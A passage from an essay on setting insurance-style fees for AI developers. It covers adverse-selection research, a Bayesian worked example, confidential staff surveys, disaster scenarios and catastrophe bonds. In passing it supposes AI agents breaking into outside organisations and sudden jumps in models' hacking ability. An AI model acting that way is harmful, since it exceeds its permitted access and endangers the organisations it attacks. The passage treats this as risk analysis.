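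Chiappori and Salanié found no evidence that drivers knew more about their own risk than insurers did. An earlier American study, by Puelz and Snow, had found a link between higher risk and fuller cover, but later work showed that it could have come from a badly specified statistical model. Even a real link would not prove that drivers knew their risk, since fuller cover may also make people drive less carefully. Chiappori warned against generalising from cars to other kinds of insurance. Inexperienced drivers may not yet know how dangerous they are, and the same could be true of a company with a new model.

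Later results were more varied. *Asymmetric information in insurance*, by Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues, did find a positive correlation between cover and risk in a French dataset. A review by Cohen and Siegelman concluded that the correlation appears in some markets and groups of policies but not in others. Healthcare Economist (2010) summarises the review's possible reasons for a missing correlation: customers may have no useful private information, they may fail to use what they have, or the insurer may predict risk better than they do. OpenAI's failure to use its own logs resembles the second case, and Hugging Face briefly understood the July attack better than OpenAI did.

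All these studies looked at people who could buy insurance. Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, studied people insurers would have rejected, which is closer to the position of a developer seeking cover for catastrophes. He used an American survey that asked older people the percentage chance that they would enter a nursing home within five years, become too ill to work normally within ten, or live to a given age. He then compared their answers with what happened to them. Among those insurers would have rejected for long-term care, disability or life insurance, the answers helped predict the outcome even after he accounted for the information insurers use to set prices. Among those who could buy insurance, he found no statistically significant evidence of private information.

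Hendren also calculated how much private information it takes to destroy a market. For example, an applicant may have a 20% chance of a loss, while everyone at least as risky as she is has an average chance of 30%. Any policy that attracts her will attract them too, so the insurer must price it for a 30% risk. The odds of a loss are 0.25 for her and about 0.43 for the group, so she would have to accept a markup of about 71% to get insurance. If nobody would pay the markup they face, insurers cannot profitably sell to anyone. He estimated that the rejected groups would have to accept markups of 82% for long-term care, 66% for disability and 42% for life insurance. His explanation was that there is only one way to be healthy, while people can be sick in many ways that insurers cannot observe.

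If AI developers are similar, the companies that insurers least want to cover could have the most private information. Trout's scheme prevents the market from collapsing by making participation compulsory, so private information would distort the fees without driving anyone out.

Hendren's results also count against the need for an elaborate mechanism. The survey asked plain questions without the Bayesian Truth Serum, and the answers contained useful information even though many were simply 0, 50 or 100%. However, respondents had little reason to lie, because no insurer would use their answers to set their premiums. A government could try to create similar conditions by having an independent body survey developers' staff confidentially and by not using the answers to set fees. Researchers could test the answers as Hendren did, by asking about events that happen often enough to check, such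 as whether a company's AI agents will break into an outside organisation in the next six months. If staff answers did not improve on predictions made from public information, there would be little reason to pay for their views on rarer disasters.

### A worked example

An invented case shows how much money might be at stake. Outsiders put the chance that a developer causes a $100 billion disaster at 1% a year, so the fee is $1 billion a year. The company has hidden a near-miss that is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Its staff also hold a private judgement, based on things they cannot document, that is 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real.

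By Bayes' rule, officials multiply the odds by each of these likelihood ratios. The starting odds are 1 to 99. The near-miss raises them to 4 to 99, a probability of about 3.9%, and the judgement raises them to 4.8 to 99, or about 4.6%. The correct fee is therefore about $4.6 billion, and the original fee was $3.6 billion too low. Disclosing the near-miss accounts for $2.9 billion of that. Eliciting the judgement perfectly could add about $0.7 billion.

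Different likelihood ratios change the answer considerably:

| Ratio for the near-miss | Ratio for the judgement | Fee after disclosure | Change from elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.02 | $3.9 billion | +$0.07 billion |
| 4 | 1.2 | $3.9 billion | +$0.7 billion |
| 4 | 2 | $3.9 billion | +$3.6 billion |
| 4 | 0.5 | $3.9 billion | −$1.9 billion |
| 1.2 | 4 | $1.2 billion | +$3.4 billion |

If a near-miss has a ratio of 4, elicitation corrects the fee more than disclosure does once the ratio for the staff's judgement exceeds about 1.8. If the ratio for that judgement is below 1, the staff know something reassuring, and the company has an honest reason to want officials to hear it.

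These calculations assume that the staff's judgement reflects evidence beyond the near-miss. If the staff are worried because of the near-miss, an official who has already seen the log and then multiplies by 1.2 counts some of the same evidence twice. In the 2026 cases, much of the employees' alarm followed incidents that had become public, so their judgement may add little independent evidence.

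Correcting a fee upward by $0.7 billion only moves money from the company to the government, so society benefits only if the higher fee leads the company to take more care. If the survey cost $50 million a year, it would pay for itself by reducing the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.05 percentage points, leaving aside what the company spent on the extra care. That is not a demanding target if officials receive the developer's judgement accurately and give it full weight. But if one honest developer's estimate of 4.6% is averaged with those of 99 experts who say 3.9%, the fee rises by only about $7 million, which is unlikely to change what the company does.

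Elicitation is therefore most worthwhile when staff have strong views that rest on little documentary evidence, and when officials can tell those views from opinions the staff held before they joined. Nobody knows whether a company meets both conditions until inspectors have seen its records.

### Where elicitation would help most

A truth-telling mechanism would probably be most useful for forecasts of unreleased models. Anthropic's November amendment to its prospectus rested partly on such forecasts. Outsiders cannot test a model that does not yet exist, and there are no logs of its behavior. The researchers planning it may have a much better idea than anyone else of what it will do, but the company has commercial reasons to keep the plans secret. If researchers at several companies privately expected a sudden jump in hacking ability, a confidential survey could warn officials months before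 any evaluation could.

Elicitation could also help officials learn about a company's safety culture. An employee who has seen many small decisions may have an accurate impression of it that she could never prove. Officials would need to pay her personally and keep her anonymous, because a company answering for her might report something else. Even then, she might own shares that would lose value if the fee were high, and the payment would have to outweigh that too.

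Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Joseph at Anthropic have shared some of this judgement publicly for free. A payment scheme would be valuable mainly for getting the views of people who are less willing to speak, or who would say something different in private.

### Simpler ways to set the fee

A government could leave developers off the panel and ask only independent experts. This would remove the main conflict of interest, and with it most of the need for large payments. The experts would know less than the developers, but officials could give them the auditors' reports, the incident records and the results of tests on internal models. In the worked example, a panel with that information should arrive at about $3.9 billion.

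The panel would also need to know how much a disaster would cost, and the United States already has a system for estimating losses from events that have never happened. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe how the Treasury Department sends insurers a description of an imaginary terrorist attack each year and asks what it would cost them and the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. All but the smallest relevant insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of them respond. The government spends only $4 million to $7 million a year on the whole terrorism insurance programme.

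Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. It would improve estimates of the damage but not of the probability, because insurers know how much a ruined data centre costs but have no special knowledge of whether an AI agent will ruin one. Better damage estimates could still matter more than elicitation. One of the Treasury's scenarios, an attack on nuclear power plants, put losses at more than $240 billion. If the disaster in the worked example would cost $240 billion instead of $100 billion, the fee after disclosure should be $9.3 billion, not $3.9 billion. That $5.4 billion correction is more than seven times what the private judgement added. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe might be far larger than a terrorist attack and might set off others, so insurers' estimates would be least reliable for the worst cases.

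Financial markets could provide a rough probability of catastrophe. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay a high return, but investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Investors who underestimate the risk lose money, so they have a reason to be accurate without a separate truth-telling mechanism. Because they would need information to price the bonds, the proposal requires developers to publish risk measures and submit to outside audits.

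The bond prices would be hard to interpret, though. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year but would pay investors 10% to 14%, because they would demand extra for bearing a poorly understood risk. The first bonds would cover $350 million to $500 million in total, at most 0.5% of the losses from a $100 billion disaster. A payout would be worthless after a catastrophe that destroyed the financial system, and investors would have no reason to price that risk correctly.

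Independent experts, insurers and bond investors would all rely on auditors who had seen the companies' records. A government could start with those audits and add a small, confidential survey of developers' staff. It would not use the answers to set the fee until they had predicted ordinary incidents better than outsiders' answers did. Developers could still argue for a lower fee, but only with evidence that the panel could check.
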